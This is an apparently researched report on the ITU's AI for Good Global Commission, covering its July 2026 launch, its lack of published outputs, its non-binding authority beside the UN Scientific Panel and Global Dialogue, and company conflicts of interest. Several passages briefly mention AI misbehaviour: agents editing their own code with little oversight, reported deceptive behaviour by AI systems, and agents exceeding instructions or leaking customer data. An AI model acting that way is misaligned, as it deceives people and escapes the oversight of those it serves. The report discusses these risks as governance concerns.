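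The second request would be easier to meet because the ITU would not have to add any members. It could, for instance, publish each draft call to action, take written comments for a month and explain which ones it had accepted. But Commissioners could ignore the comments, which is why the signatories also asked for participation inside the Commission.

### A changed web page and promised new members

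A copy of the AI for Good Global Commission's "About Us" page saved on 30 June, two days before the official launch, describes the members as leaders "from government, business, civil society, and international institutions". A copy saved on 19 August omits "civil society" from that sentence. Both copies include the word "multistakeholder".

The August page also has a new sentence saying that "New Commissioners are set to join" and will widen the range of "stakeholder perspectives". That sentence was already on the Commission's home page by 11 August.

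The launch, the first meeting and the open letter all fell between the two saved copies of the "About Us" page. The copies don't show exactly when the wording changed, and the ITU hasn't given a reason. The change may have come before the letter, because the launch announcement of 2 July already described the Commission as bringing together leaders "from government, business and international organizations", without mentioning civil society.

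The new wording describes the 44 founding members more accurately than the old one. It doesn't rule out seats for civil society later, since "stakeholder perspectives" could mean unions, universities or rights groups, though it could equally mean more companies. The founders have given no names, numbers or dates for the new appointments.

By early December 2026 there was no sign of a 45th Commissioner or of a public reply to the letter. The ITU mentioned neither the letter nor new members in its closing statement on the summit, issued the day after ECNL announced the letter. The signatories had asked to meet Bogdan-Martin in Geneva that week, so she may have answered them privately.

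## What happened at the first meeting on 8 July 2026, and what has followed?

The Commissioners met for the first time in Geneva on 8 July 2026, after a public launch at the AI for Good Global Summit. Two days later the ITU reported that they had called for "urgent action" on trust, access and practical uses of AI. The Commission seems to have produced nothing public since. A search up to early December 2026 found no call to action, working group, funding pledge or second meeting.

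### The keynote and the public launch

Bogdan-Martin gave a keynote that morning, mostly about "agency", by which she meant people's power to decide whether, when and how AI acts on their behalf. She said AI agents may soon be able to edit their own code and build other agents with little or no human oversight. She also repeated an unattributed warning that the next AI system people build could be the last one they can control.

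On the day of the first meeting, the Commission's vice-chair raised loss of control, which the founders had left out of both their introductory texts. She didn't ask the Commission to work on it. In the prepared text of her speech, she mentions the Commission only once, near the end, as a reason for hope alongside the wider AI for Good community.

One of her examples is relevant to the Commission's question about data in many languages. A pregnant woman who asks a popular chatbot about swollen legs in English will probably get a warning about pre-eclampsia, a complication that kills more than 70,000 mothers a year. If she asks in Kiswahili, the reply might be that she needn't worry. Israel Adegoke, an engineer in Lagos, responded by building a speech recognition system that runs offline on simple devices and adapting it to Kiswahili.

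Tómasdóttir, Iceland's president, gave one of the summit's opening addresses. According to her office, she said that no country can govern AI alone and that "no company can earn trust alone." She also wanted young people to help make policy, because they will live with the decisions. She made these remarks to the summit, not in the Commission's session, and her office published nothing from her about what the Commission should deliver. In an open letter the next day, civil society groups applied a similar principle to the Commission itself.

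Kagame and Benioff presented the Commission in a fireside chat moderated by Bogdan-Martin. The fullest accounts come from Rwandan news outlets, which focused on their president. According to KT Press's *‘I Thought I Needed a Break’*, Kagame had meant to step back after his years as co-chair of the Broadband Commission, but thought AI was too important for him to decline the new role. He asked governments and companies not to treat AI as another field for geopolitical rivalry.

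Kagame argued that neither governments nor companies could meet people's expectations on their own. In the New Times report, republished by allAfrica as *Success of New Commission On AI Depends On Public, Private Cooperation* (2026), he said that the Commission already has a clear vision and that "this delivery process" will define where it goes. He cited the Broadband Commission as proof that such a body can get results. Neither outlet reported him naming a project, a sum of money or a date.

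Benioff described a looser role for the Commission, telling the audience that it was "a conversation" and not a regulator or rulemaker. KT Press reported that he wanted it to encourage governments, businesses and researchers to face hard questions about AI before the technology outruns public understanding. He also hoped it would match the influence of the Broadband Commission.

In his remarks at the Commission's launch, published on his website, Paul Kagame said, "The objective isn't just to have a conversation." He wanted the members' agreed actions to lead to "tangible and practical outcomes". He and Benioff may not disagree, since Benioff was explaining what powers the Commission lacks and Kagame was describing what should follow its discussions. A group with no power to make rules can still organise a training scheme or pay for data centres. But the two men set different standards, because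 a conversation succeeds if the right people keep turning up, while outsiders can check whether an outcome exists. The ITU had already taken a position closer to Kagame's in the *Strategic Overview*, where it promised more than dialogue.

### What Singapore asked for

Josephine Teo, Singapore's digital minister, made the most specific requests of the day in a public session introducing the Commission. Her ministry, MDDI, published her answers in *Transcript of Minister Josephine Teo’s Response* (2026). When Bogdan-Martin asked what she would like to see from the Commission, Teo replied that it could do things that individual countries would find very difficult.

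She wanted countries to share their experience of using AI well. She also asked for guidance on how to choose partners and suppliers, what to buy from them and which terms to accept. Finally, she wanted help working out how a society gets lasting value from AI, because she didn't think individual projects would be enough.

The Commission could respond to the request about buying by publishing model contract terms and a list of questions to ask suppliers. These could help a small country's health ministry, which may not know what other governments pay for the same cloud service, or whether it can take its patients' records with it when a contract ends. Several Commissioners run companies that sell to governments, so they know the answers, but sharing them would help their customers bargain with those companies.

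Before the trip, the ministry set out a wider agenda in *Minister Josephine Teo's Visit to Geneva, Switzerland* (MDDI, 2026). Teo would argue for moving from pilot projects to using AI across whole sectors, for partnerships to carry out the work, and for governance that is "portable and interoperable across borders". This could mean that a company whose product passes a safety test in Singapore doesn't have to repeat the whole test in Estonia. Such an arrangement would fall under AI Trust, the focus area in which the founders promise the least.

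Teo and Bogdan-Martin described the Commission's goal slightly differently. Teo thought the Commission was well placed to help countries "turn AI ambition into AI adoption". Bogdan-Martin said at the fireside chat that the ambition was "not simply to advance AI adoption" but also to expand opportunity and strengthen trust. Both aims fit the founding texts, but a government that mainly wants more AI would probably choose different first projects from one that mainly wants safer AI.

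### The Commission's own session

After the fireside chat, Kagame chaired the first meeting alongside Benioff and Bogdan-Martin. In his opening remarks, he told members that AI would change healthcare, education and energy, and that they had to keep it from widening existing inequalities, according to *Kagame launches global AI commission* on the local news site Umunota. The wording differs from the version his office published, perhaps because of translation, but the substance is the same.

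Public accounts confirm the attendance of only four Commissioners: the three leaders and Tómasdóttir, whose office confirmed that she was there. Teo almost certainly attended too, since her ministry had announced that she would and she spoke at the public session the same day. Two others were in Geneva that week, though this does not show that they went to the Commission's meeting. The musician will.i.am appeared at summit events, and *Namibia joins global talks on AI governance in Geneva* (Simeon, 2026) reports that Namibia's minister Emma Theofelus attended the opening of the Global Dialogue on 6 July.

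That leaves 37 members, and the organisers have not published an attendance list. The ITU had listed nine future Commissioners as summit speakers, so a few more were probably in town, and others may have joined by video or sent deputies. Several reports state that the Commission "brings together 44 commissioners", but that figure is the total membership. The ITU would probably have mentioned it if Nvidia's Huang and Amazon's Jassy had both attended.

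No account states whether the session was open to journalists. Reporters quoted all three leaders from the fireside chat but nobody from the discussion among members, so the session was probably closed, at least after Kagame's opening remarks. The ITU's guide to recordings of the week, reprinted in eTrade for all's *Geneva Digital Week unites the world to harness AI for humanity*, lists UN Web TV for the Global Dialogue and YouTube for the summit but has no separate entry for the Commission.

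The search found no agenda, summary, minutes or joint statement for the meeting. Closed meetings are common for groups like this, and a minister may speak more frankly about a supplier when no reporters are present. But the Commission could have met in private and still published an agenda beforehand and a summary afterwards.

### The same three themes before and after

The only official account of what the Commissioners said together is one sentence in the ITU's closing press release of 10 July. The table compares that sentence with what Benioff and the ITU had said before the meeting.

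| Theme | Benioff to Axios, 1 July | ITU, morning of 8 July | ITU, 10 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | "trust and safety" | "strengthen trust" | "trust" |
| Access | "strengthening AI infrastructure" | "expand access" | "equitable access" |
| Uses of AI | health, education, food security and disaster response | "solve real-world challenges" | "real-world AI solutions" |

The themes hardly changed, and they are also the three focus areas listed on the AI for Good Global Commission's website by 30 June. The ITU's report adds the demand for urgency and the word "equitable", and leaves out safety and Benioff's four fields of work. It doesn't specify who should act, on what or by when.

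The press release covered a week with 12,000 participants and had little room for detail, so the members may have discussed all four fields at length. They may also have spent most of the time on introductions, which would have taken almost an hour and a half if all 44 had attended and spoken for two minutes each. The published result is an endorsement of priorities that the founders had chosen in advance. Benioff had told Axios that the meeting would focus on where the group was "uniquely positioned to act together", but the ITU hasn't reported that members agreed on any such area.

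### Other announcements of the same week

Readers can easily mistake what other parts of the ITU did that week for the Commission's work, especially because the Commission and the much larger programme around it are both called "AI for Good".

The most likely source of confusion is the Focus Group on Agentic AI, which the ITU launched on 9 July, the day after the Commission met. Constantin (2026) explained in *UN’s digital agency launches an initiative to make AI agents trustworthy*, on the technology site The Next Web, that the ITU usually gathers experts in a focus group before any formal standard exists. This one will develop ways to identify AI agents, keep them within limits and make them answerable to the people they act for. Without such safeguards, agents can impersonate people or take decisions that nobody authorised.

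Suppose a hospital's agent asks an insurer's agent to approve an operation. The insurer needs to know that the first agent represents the hospital and has permission to share the patient's details. Bogdan-Martin made a similar point in her keynote, saying that agents have no phone numbers, passports or ID numbers.

In its closing release, the ITU credits the focus group to AI for Good and describes the Commission's meeting separately. The timing also suggests that the Commission did not decide to create the group. Bogdan-Martin told the summit on the morning of 8 July that the ITU was already convening standards experts on the identity of agents, and the ITU launched the group a day later. The Commission could still help, since Salesforce and other members sell or use agents and could promise to adopt any standard that results.

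The AI Skills Coalition, an ITU training programme, also announced three new partners that week. will.i.am took part as the ITU's goodwill ambassador for the programme, not as a Commissioner. Bogdan-Martin said the coalition already offered more than 200 courses in 13 languages.

Another ITU panel, the International Advisory Body on Submarine Cable Resilience, adopted a final report with recommendations at the WSIS Forum. It deals with the undersea cables that carry over 99% of international data traffic. Because this was its last meeting and the Commission's was its first, it would be unfair to expect the same results from both. But the report shows that an ITU advisory panel can agree on recommendations.

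### From August to November

On the AI for Good Global Commission's "About Us" page, the founders write that the Commission "issues clear calls to action". On 19 August, six weeks after the meeting, this was still a plan. The page had no call to action, and the space for the latest blog posts was empty.

The UN General Assembly's high-level week in September would have been a convenient time for a second gathering, because presidents and company heads travel to New York for it every year. The Broadband Commission held its annual meeting there in September 2024, just before a UN summit on the future, the ITU reported. In 2026, the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies announced a day-long conference on AI for 21 September in *UN Digital Cooperation Day 2026*. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), from New York University's Center on International Cooperation,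 describes AI as "everywhere" during the week.

The search found no sign of a Commission meeting or statement in New York. On 23 September, the ITU's Fred Werner gave an interview at the Assembly about the opportunities and risks of AI. GZERO Media's *Can AI work for everyone?* (2026) summarises the interview without mentioning the Commission, but this is weak evidence because the summary is only a few lines long and leaves out most of what was said. Individual Commissioners may also have met privately.

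In November the ITU's member states re-elected Bogdan-Martin at the Plenipotentiary Conference and chose Adel Darwish as her deputy. According to the ITU, two women will serve in its elected management for the first time. Bogdan-Martin's re-election means the Commission starts its second year with an ITU chief who helped to found it.

The ITU's home page in mid-November led with the elections and a climate pledge and didn't mention the Commission. A home page has room for only a few items, so the omission is weak evidence of what governments think of the Commission. The conference's resolutions would be better evidence, because a resolution could give the Commission a mandate, a budget or a duty to report.

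The search for results covered ITU announcements, Council papers, the Commission's website in August and news coverage from August onwards. It would have missed a document that the founders posted on the website in the autumn or circulated only among members. But a call to action is meant to mobilise people, so the founders would have little reason not to publicise one.

### The Antalya AI Pledge

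The ITU did launch a set of AI commitments that autumn, but with the hosts of COP31, that year's UN climate conference in Antalya, Türkiye. The ITU (2026) announced the Antalya AI Pledge on 16 November, backed by a first group of governments, companies, research institutions and civil society organisations.

Signatories promise measurable action in four areas. They will use more low- and zero-emission power for AI and make data centres use energy and water more efficiently. They will apply recognised sustainability standards when they design, manage or buy AI systems, and reuse more hardware. They will support the measurement and reporting of AI's environmental effects. The fourth area is money and technical infrastructure for using AI against climate change, particularly in developing countries and small island states.

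The announcement does not mention the Commission, Kagame or Benioff. The ITU will follow up through its climate programme, Green Digital Action, with progress tracked at the annual climate conferences until 2030. Some Commissioners' companies or governments may have signed, but they would have done so on their own behalf. The only visible link to the Commission is Bogdan-Martin, its vice-chair, who speaks for the ITU in the announcement.

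The ITU could evidently assemble a coalition on AI without the Commission, and the resulting pledge looks much like the kind of document the Commission has promised: a short statement of priorities, practical commitments and an invitation for others to join. It also has a timetable for checking progress, which the Commission's founders haven't offered for their own calls. It deals with energy too, a word that appears in neither of the Commission's founding texts, although Bogdan-Martin warned in her July keynote that AI's electricity use was on course to more than double by 2030.

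The Commissioners are next scheduled to meet at the 2027 AI for Good summit, almost a year after their first meeting. That summit will be held back-to-back with the Geneva AI Summit, which is part of a separate series of meetings between governments and which Switzerland will host on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to Pax Christi International's *Governing AI in Geneva*.

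## What authority does the Commission have, and how does it compare with other UN bodies on AI?

The Commission can't make rules for governments, companies or even its own members. Neither the Commission's "About Us" page nor the *Strategic Overview* states that anyone must obey a call to action. A minister can turn a call into a bill, and a chief executive can order staff to follow it, but the authority to do so comes from that person's own job.

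### Which ITU texts are binding

The ITU administers binding treaties, but their force does not pass to a commission it hosts. Under the ITU's Constitution, its founding treaty, three instruments bind every member state: the Constitution itself, a Convention that fills in the details, and the Administrative Regulations, which come in two sets.

The better known set is the Radio Regulations. They contain the agreements on radio spectrum and governments' duties to one another, such as protecting distress frequencies from interference. Governments revise these rules at world conferences, normally every three to four years. The other set, the International Telecommunication Regulations, contains general principles for international services offered to the public. The ITU describes both sets as binding on all member states.

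Even these treaties don't bind companies directly. Each government has promised to make the operators it authorises obey the rules if they run international services or could cause harmful interference abroad. A phone company that breaks the Radio Regulations therefore deals with its national regulator, and the ITU deals with the government.

The Constitution also lists the organs of the ITU: the Plenipotentiary Conference, the Council, world conferences on telecommunications, three specialised sectors and the General Secretariat. The Commission isn't one of them. Bogdan-Martin, who sits on the Commission, directs the secretariat and is the ITU's legal representative, but only member states can amend the treaties.

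Most of what the ITU publishes is voluntary. It has more than 6,000 technical standards in force, known as Recommendations, which it says are non-mandatory until countries adopt them in national law. In the International Telecommunication Regulations, a treaty, governments wrote that a reference to a Recommendation doesn't give it "the same legal status" as the treaty itself. Companies still follow most Recommendations because, as the ITU explains, the standards let networks connect with one another. A manufacturer that ignored them might make equipment that nobody could use.

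The ITU's AI standards are also voluntary. One of them, adopted in March 2025, explains how to benchmark foundation models, the large models that developers adapt for many tasks. According to Stokel-Walker, its backers call it the first international standard of its kind, but developers don't have to run the tests unless a law or a customer requires it.

Governments had an opportunity to strengthen the Commission's authority at the Plenipotentiary Conference in Doha, which ended on 27 November 2026. *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (Gibson, 2026) lists what they agreed on AI: promoting its secure and interoperable use, supporting international standards and best practices, and helping developing countries build skills. The list includes neither the Commission nor any plan for binding rules on AI. Of the 179 states that attended, 158 signed the conference's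 Final Acts, according to CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards*. Only authorised users can open the provisional text, so the public cannot check whether any of the resolutions mentions the Commission.

A call to action may most closely resemble the "non-binding Opinions" that an ITU policy forum adopted in the Bahamas two months before Doha. IT-Online reported that governments, industry, academia, civil society and technical experts all took part. That is a wider range of participants than the Commission has.

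### From a call to action to a legal duty

Suppose the Commissioners call on AI developers at their 2027 meeting to report serious incidents, such as an AI agent breaking into another company's computers or a medical chatbot giving advice that kills a patient. No company would be obliged to comply until several other things had happened.

1. The Commissioners agree on a text. The founders have published no voting rule, so it isn't clear whether one unhappy member could block it. Once issued, the call creates no legal duty, even for members who supported it.
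2. Some companies promise to follow it. Anthropic or Google could start sending reports within weeks. They could usually stop again without breaking the law, although in some countries a consumer regulator can act against a company that misleads its customers. OpenAI and Meta, which have no seats, might ignore the call.
3. Experts settle the details, including which incidents count as serious, who receives the reports and how quickly. An ITU standards group could write a common reporting form. That form would be another voluntary Recommendation.
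4. A government puts the duty into law. Nigeria is already developing a law on AI, according to Munga (2026), in *Another Commission for Global AI Governance. How Can It Deliver for Africa?*, and its communications minister, Bosun Tijani, is a Commissioner. He could propose a clause requiring developers to report incidents on the ITU form, which Nigeria's legislature would then have to pass.
5. A regulator enforces the law. It needs staff who understand AI, the power to demand documents, and a penalty large enough to matter. A foreign developer that found the rule too costly could stop offering its product in Nigeria.

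The duty would then exist in only one country. Other governments would have to pass their own laws, perhaps with different definitions and deadlines.

A treaty could commit many governments to do so at once, but the ITU's treaties are a poor fit because they deal with telecommunications, and mainly commit states to police network operators. Governments would have to negotiate something new, and they already disagree about the existing treaties. Before Doha, some wanted to reopen the International Telecommunication Regulations and others wanted to stop reviewing them. The Internet Society, a non-profit that supports an open internet, opposed new talks because an attempt in 2012 had divided governments. CircleID notes that the ITU didn't explain in its closing announcement how the dispute ended.

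The European Union already has a reporting duty of this kind. Under Article 55 of its AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act classes as carrying "systemic risk", must report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. The duty has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has had the power to enforce it since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine a developer up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month.

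The EU AI Act applies to any developer that places its models on the EU market, wherever it is based. The largest American companies therefore have to report to Brussels whether or not they sign anything in Geneva, and a call from the AI for Good Commission would add little in Europe. It could still be useful elsewhere if developers agreed to send the same reports to governments in Africa and Asia, or to publish them, neither of which Article 55 requires.

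Tomas Lamanauskas, then Bogdan-Martin's deputy, told a panel at the July summit that binding global frameworks were essentially out of reach in the current political climate, according to Stokel-Walker. That left "national frameworks applied globally" and company policies that apply wherever people use a product.

### The Global Dialogue and the Scientific Panel

The Global Dialogue and the Scientific Panel can't make binding rules either, but governments gave both a written mandate. The UN General Assembly created them through resolution 79/325, which it adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025.

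The UN General Assembly's resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), sets the rules for the Scientific Panel's membership. The Panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The UN Secretary-General holds an open call with published criteria and recommends a list, and the General Assembly makes the appointments. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff can't serve. Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal interests that could affect their independence, and members must keep those disclosures up to date. The Commission's founders have announced no comparable rules, and 12 of the 27 companies on it are American.

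The General Assembly agreed on the scientific panel's rules by consensus, but not on its members. It approved the 40 names by 117 votes to two, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*.

Each year the Panel publishes a summary of the evidence on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. The summary must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so it could estimate, for example, how often AI agents exceed their instructions, but couldn't tell governments to license the companies that make those agents.

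The Global Dialogue is an annual meeting of up to two days that alternates between Geneva and New York. It has no fixed membership. The president of the General Assembly appoints two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. They choose the main topics and write a summary afterwards. The co-chairs for 2026 were Rein Tammsaar and Egriselda López, the UN ambassadors of Estonia and El Salvador.

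The co-chairs of the next Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, have a harder task because they must hold talks between governments to agree "common understandings" on the priorities for international AI governance. These would feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, at which the Assembly may also decide whether to continue the Dialogue and the Panel. The understandings wouldn't be binding, but they would come from governments in general, whereas only eight countries have a president or minister on the Commission.

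| | The Commission | Global Dialogue | Scientific Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who created it | The ITU, with Kagame and Benioff | UN General Assembly, resolution 79/325 | UN General Assembly, resolution 79/325 |
| Who chooses the members | Not published | No fixed members; the Assembly's president appoints the co-chairs | The Assembly, from a list by the UN Secretary-General |
| What it produces | Calls to action (none found by early December 2026) | A co-chairs' summary and, in 2027, common understandings | A yearly summary report, plus thematic briefs |
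| To whom it reports | Nobody, under its published rules | No formal reporting line; its work feeds into the review of the Global Digital Compact | The Dialogue, with updates to the Assembly up to twice a year |

Governments limited the Dialogue and the Panel to non-military AI. The Commission's founders also left out military uses, so autonomous weapons fall outside the declared work of all three bodies.

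### How the Panel's findings could reach the Commission

One paragraph of resolution 79/325 could connect the Panel with the Commission. In it, the General Assembly encourages the UN's specialized agencies, which include the ITU, to take the work of the Panel and the Dialogue into account when they help countries build capacity to use AI. Jane Munga, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and a former adviser to Kenya's government, thinks this is "precisely where the Commission can add value". The Panel would describe the opportunities and risks, and the Commission would work out practical responses.

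Just before the Dialogue, Yoshua Bengio, one of the Panel's co-chairs, pointed to growing evidence of deceptive behaviour by AI systems and said that science can't currently guarantee that more capable systems won't cause catastrophic harm. He was speaking in interviews with UN News, republished as allAfrica's *Global Push for AI Governance Amid Warnings of 'Catastrophic Harm'* (2026). The Panel may not prescribe a remedy for this risk, but the Commissioners could. They might call on developers to test every new model for deception and share the results with the Panel, which would then have better evidence for its next report.

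The ITU is well placed to share findings between the Commission and the Panel and Dialogue. It is part of the joint secretariat for both the Panel and the Dialogue, along with UNESCO and the UN's digital technology office, according to its report to the Council. Panel members also gave talks and held working sessions at the AI for Good summit in July.

The Assembly only "encourages" agencies to use the Panel's findings, and only for capacity-building, such as training regulators and widening access to computing power. Nothing in the Assembly's paragraph on this applies to companies. The Commission's founders say they will draw on scientific research, but they haven't said that Commissioners must read the Panel's report or respond to it. It would help if each call to action named the Panel finding behind it or explained why there isn't one.

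ECNL and the other civil society groups that wrote to Bogdan-Martin in July also asked the ITU to clarify how the Commission relates to the Dialogue, the Panel and other UN work on AI. They said that with so many processes under way, they need to know how these fit together to decide where to engage. A small rights group in Nepal or Uganda may be able to afford only one trip to Geneva or New York a year, and could waste it on the wrong process.

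The ITU had offered a partial explanation in a press release on 8 July, the day before ECNL announced the letter. It said the Dialogue sets the stage for international cooperation, the summit's policy sessions build on it, and the Commission then helps to "define practical pathways". This gives a rough order of events but doesn't explain who passes what to whom, or what happens if the Commissioners and the Dialogue's co-chairs choose different priorities. In August, the "About Us" page had only the founders' one-sentence promise to "complement" the other two bodies.

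### The American and Chinese positions

The US government opposes global governance of AI. White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios said "we totally reject" it at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, according to the Daily Tribune's *U.S. 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). He argued that red tape and central control would keep people from getting the benefits of AI.

Kratsios had taken a similar position when the UN launched the Global Dialogue in New York in September 2025. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, reports that the United States was the only country to push back at that meeting. It interprets his remarks as scepticism about voluntary agreements as well as UN rules. If that is right, the Commission's lack of legal power may not be enough to win American support, although its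 many American companies can take part without their government.

The Chinese government has been friendlier to the UN. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, it supported discussions within the UN framework on setting up an international institution to govern AI. Speaking about standards at the July 2026 summit, its industry minister, Li Lecheng, called for "openness and inclusiveness" and said he wanted the idea of AI for good built into every stage of their development.

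Chinese organisations have put a lot of work into those standards. According to Stokel-Walker, a state-backed Chinese academy leads the ITU's effort to turn its benchmarking standard into a shared testing system, and Chinese experts lead its group on robots and other AI with a physical body. He argues that China has understood better than other countries that standards bodies make the real decisions when treaties are impossible. If the ITU turns the Commission's calls into standards, Chinese experts could considerably influence the details, even though their government has no seat on the Commission.

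The EU has passed a binding law and supported the UN's talks. Roberto Viola of the European Commission called the July meeting "a unique moment" in the EU's statement to it, *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026).

### Does the Commission need binding force?

Speed is a good reason for the Commission to do without binding authority. Governments decided to create the Panel and the Dialogue in September 2024, agreed the terms in August 2025 and held the first full Dialogue in July 2026. That two-day discussion took place almost 22 months after the decision to create it. A treaty with duties and penalties would probably take much longer, whereas a chief executive persuaded at a meeting can change company policy the same week.

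The founders also argue that it helps to connect the people who build AI with the people who make policy. These groups also meet elsewhere. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) notes that the G7 group of rich democracies brought AI executives to its leaders' summit in Évian in the summer of 2026. But Namibia and Togo aren't in the G7, and their ministers may get few chances outside the Commission to question the heads of Nvidia and Amazon.

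A voluntary priority can also become more influential when enough important people endorse it. Stokel-Walker thinks the Commission could make it harder for companies and states to act alone. Philippe Metzger, who runs the International Electrotechnical Commission, a standards body, told him that following international standards gives a company credibility and access to markets, and makes it "more bankable". A lender might insist on a standard that the law doesn't require. Pledges can also raise large sums, at least on paper, as the ITU's $100 billion connectivity drive showed.

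The comparison with technical standards is imperfect, however, because the incentives differ. Telecom companies follow ITU standards because they lose customers if their equipment doesn't connect. A developer that reports a serious AI incident faces bad publicity and perhaps lawsuits, while its competitors and the public get most of the benefit of learning from it. It therefore has a reason to stay quiet, especially if its rivals do. Developers have a similar reason not to delay a model for more safety tests. A law can change this by imposing the same duty on every company in the market, including those that would never have volunteered.

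Bengio told UN News that the world lacks the right national and international governance tools. Maria Ressa, his fellow co-chair, said that no country can deal with AI on its own and that the UN is the body that could provide a multilateral solution, if its member states were willing to act. Neither was discussing the Commission, and neither set out a treaty. But if they are right about the size of the risk, a promise that companies can drop when it becomes expensive is an inadequate response.

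The choice also depends on what the Commissioners can agree on. Axios expected them to struggle over concrete goals, partly because of "calls for digital sovereignty", meaning countries' demands to control the data, computers and software they rely on. It added that "responsible AI" may sound good in Geneva but be harder to apply in companies and countries whose rules are diverging. For example, one government might require hospitals to keep patient records on servers inside the country, while its neighbour allows them to use an American cloud. Both governments could sign a call for responsible AI in healthcare, but a supplier would still need a different system for each country.

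The United States and many other governments may not mean the same thing by sovereignty. At the New Delhi summit, Kratsios urged countries to achieve "real AI sovereignty" by building on American technology, according to New India Abroad's *US rejects global AI governance, pushes sovereign stack at Delhi summit*, but many governments see that dependence as the problem. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes countries having to choose between closed American systems and Chinese models that anyone can download, without fully controlling either.

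Axios thought the Commission might do best at bringing AI to people without internet access. That work also needs the least new law. If MTN or Vodafone promised to build phone masts in areas without coverage, a government could put the promise into an ordinary contract, with dates, payments and penalties that a court would enforce.

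## Why do company heads sit beside presidents, and what are the objections?

The founders gave company heads full seats because a few companies control the most advanced AI models, the chips that run them and the networks that carry them. AI projects depend on these, and governments mostly don't own them, so a plan may fail if the companies haven't joined it.

Many critics accept that companies must take part. In a July letter to the ITU, published by ECNL, civil society groups called both governments and industry "indispensable participants". They object to a commission in which companies hold most of the seats and hardly anyone speaks for the public. Other critics worry that companies can improve their reputations with a UN title without having to do much in return.

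### The case for company seats

Control of AI is concentrated in a few places. Two countries hold roughly 90% of the computing power behind the leading AI systems, according to The Next Web's *UN's first global AI science panel* (2026), which draws on the Scientific Panel's preliminary report. Governments elsewhere can't order a foreign company to build or share anything.

Suppose Nigeria wants an AI tutor that speaks Hausa. Its government can supply schools, teachers and Hausa texts. It also needs a developer such as Cohere to adapt a model, a cloud company such as Amazon to run it and a phone network such as MTN to carry it to rural pupils. Senior people from all three companies sit on the Commission with Bosun Tijani, the Nigerian minister, who could settle the outline of the project with them in one conversation.

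Kagame made this argument at the launch, saying that neither sector could deliver alone, allAfrica reported. In the announcement published by Salesforce, Bogdan-Martin likewise said that "no organization can single-handedly put AI at the service of all humanity".

Companies also have information that governments need. A minister who wants rules for AI agents needs to know how often agents exceed their instructions, and the developers usually find out first. "Only [tech] companies know what's going on in their lab," Benioff said in a September interview reported in *Salesforce's Marc Benioff to AI industry* (Herrera, 2026). He compared today's problems with AI to the early mistakes of social media, and said companies must be responsible for their products "before people are hurt". If governments had questioned social media executives earlier and more often, they might have spotted some of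 the harm sooner.

Some evidence suggests that companies keep promises better when they work on them together. Researchers at Brown, Harvard and Stanford scored 16 companies on promises they had made to the White House from 2023 onwards (Wang, Huang and colleagues, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, 2025). The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety association, averaged 74%, while the other ten averaged 41%. The Forum had published guidance on carrying out such commitments, which may have helped. But its members include some of the richest AI developers, so they might have scored well without it.

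Including companies on the commission doesn't guarantee that a plan will work, because their own governments can overrule them. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) report in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that in June 2026 the US Department of Commerce made Anthropic disable two of its models worldwide for 18 days. If a health ministry in Namibia had built a service on one of those models, a promise from Anthropic's Jack Clark wouldn't have kept it running.

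### Where the focus areas meet members' businesses

A company can give good advice that also makes it money. A conflict of interest arises when the Commission has to choose between options and some members would earn more from one of them. This can happen in all three of its focus areas, even if everyone acts honestly.

Under AI Access, the Commission wants to close the gap in infrastructure. Amazon and Microsoft earn money when a country rents computing power from them. Nvidia can earn money whether the country rents or builds its own data centre, because both need chips. The country could instead use smaller AI models that run on the computers and phones it already has. That could suit a rural clinic with a poor connection, but it would mean less business for the cloud companies and fewer sales of data-centre chips. Qualcomm, which makes phone chips, might prefer this option.

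The companies' interests don't all align, so rivals may correct one another's advice. They are less likely to question an assumption they share, such as that a country should spend more on AI. A country might get better results by spending the same money on nurses, but the Commission has no finance or health minister to make that argument.

Connectivity raises a similar question for MTN, Vodafone and the other network operators. Villages without coverage often have too few paying customers to justify a mast. A government could pay an operator to build one, reduce the operator's fees for radio spectrum, or help residents run a small network of their own. The first two options help the operators financially, while the third could create a competitor. The operators know best what a mast costs, so the Commission needs their figures, but it should also consult somebody who has run a community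 network.

### Benioff and Salesforce

Benioff's company, Salesforce, has a direct interest in AI Trust. It sells Agentforce, a system of AI agents that can do work such as answering customers' questions. Businesses will buy more of it if they and their customers trust AI agents.

The Commission's website already praises Agentforce, a Salesforce product. Its page *Co-Chair — Marc Benioff* says that Salesforce "is leading the Agentic AI revolution with Agentforce" on a "single, trusted platform", almost the same words Salesforce uses to describe itself at the end of its press releases. This may be routine, since organisations often print the biography that a member's office sends them. But the Commission is supposed to examine what responsible AI requires, and a UN agency's website is calling the co-chair's product trusted before that work has produced anything.

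Rules on liability would affect Salesforce too. If a shop used an AI agent built on Salesforce's platform with another company's model, and the agent gave a customer's address to a stranger, the customer might sue the shop, Salesforce or the model's developer. Benioff told Herrera that responsibility lies largely with the companies that make AI. If he meant model developers, holding them liable could reduce what Salesforce has to pay. But Salesforce invests in some of those developers, so it could lose money as a shareholder.

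In the same interview, Benioff declined to say whether governments should regulate AI companies. He suggested relying on product liability law, which lets people sue a carmaker if a fault in its car injures them. The threat of a lawsuit can make a company more careful, but people usually can't sue until they have been injured, which fits badly with his wish to act "before people are hurt". Carmakers must also meet government safety standards, so his comparison supports regulation as much as it supports lawsuits.

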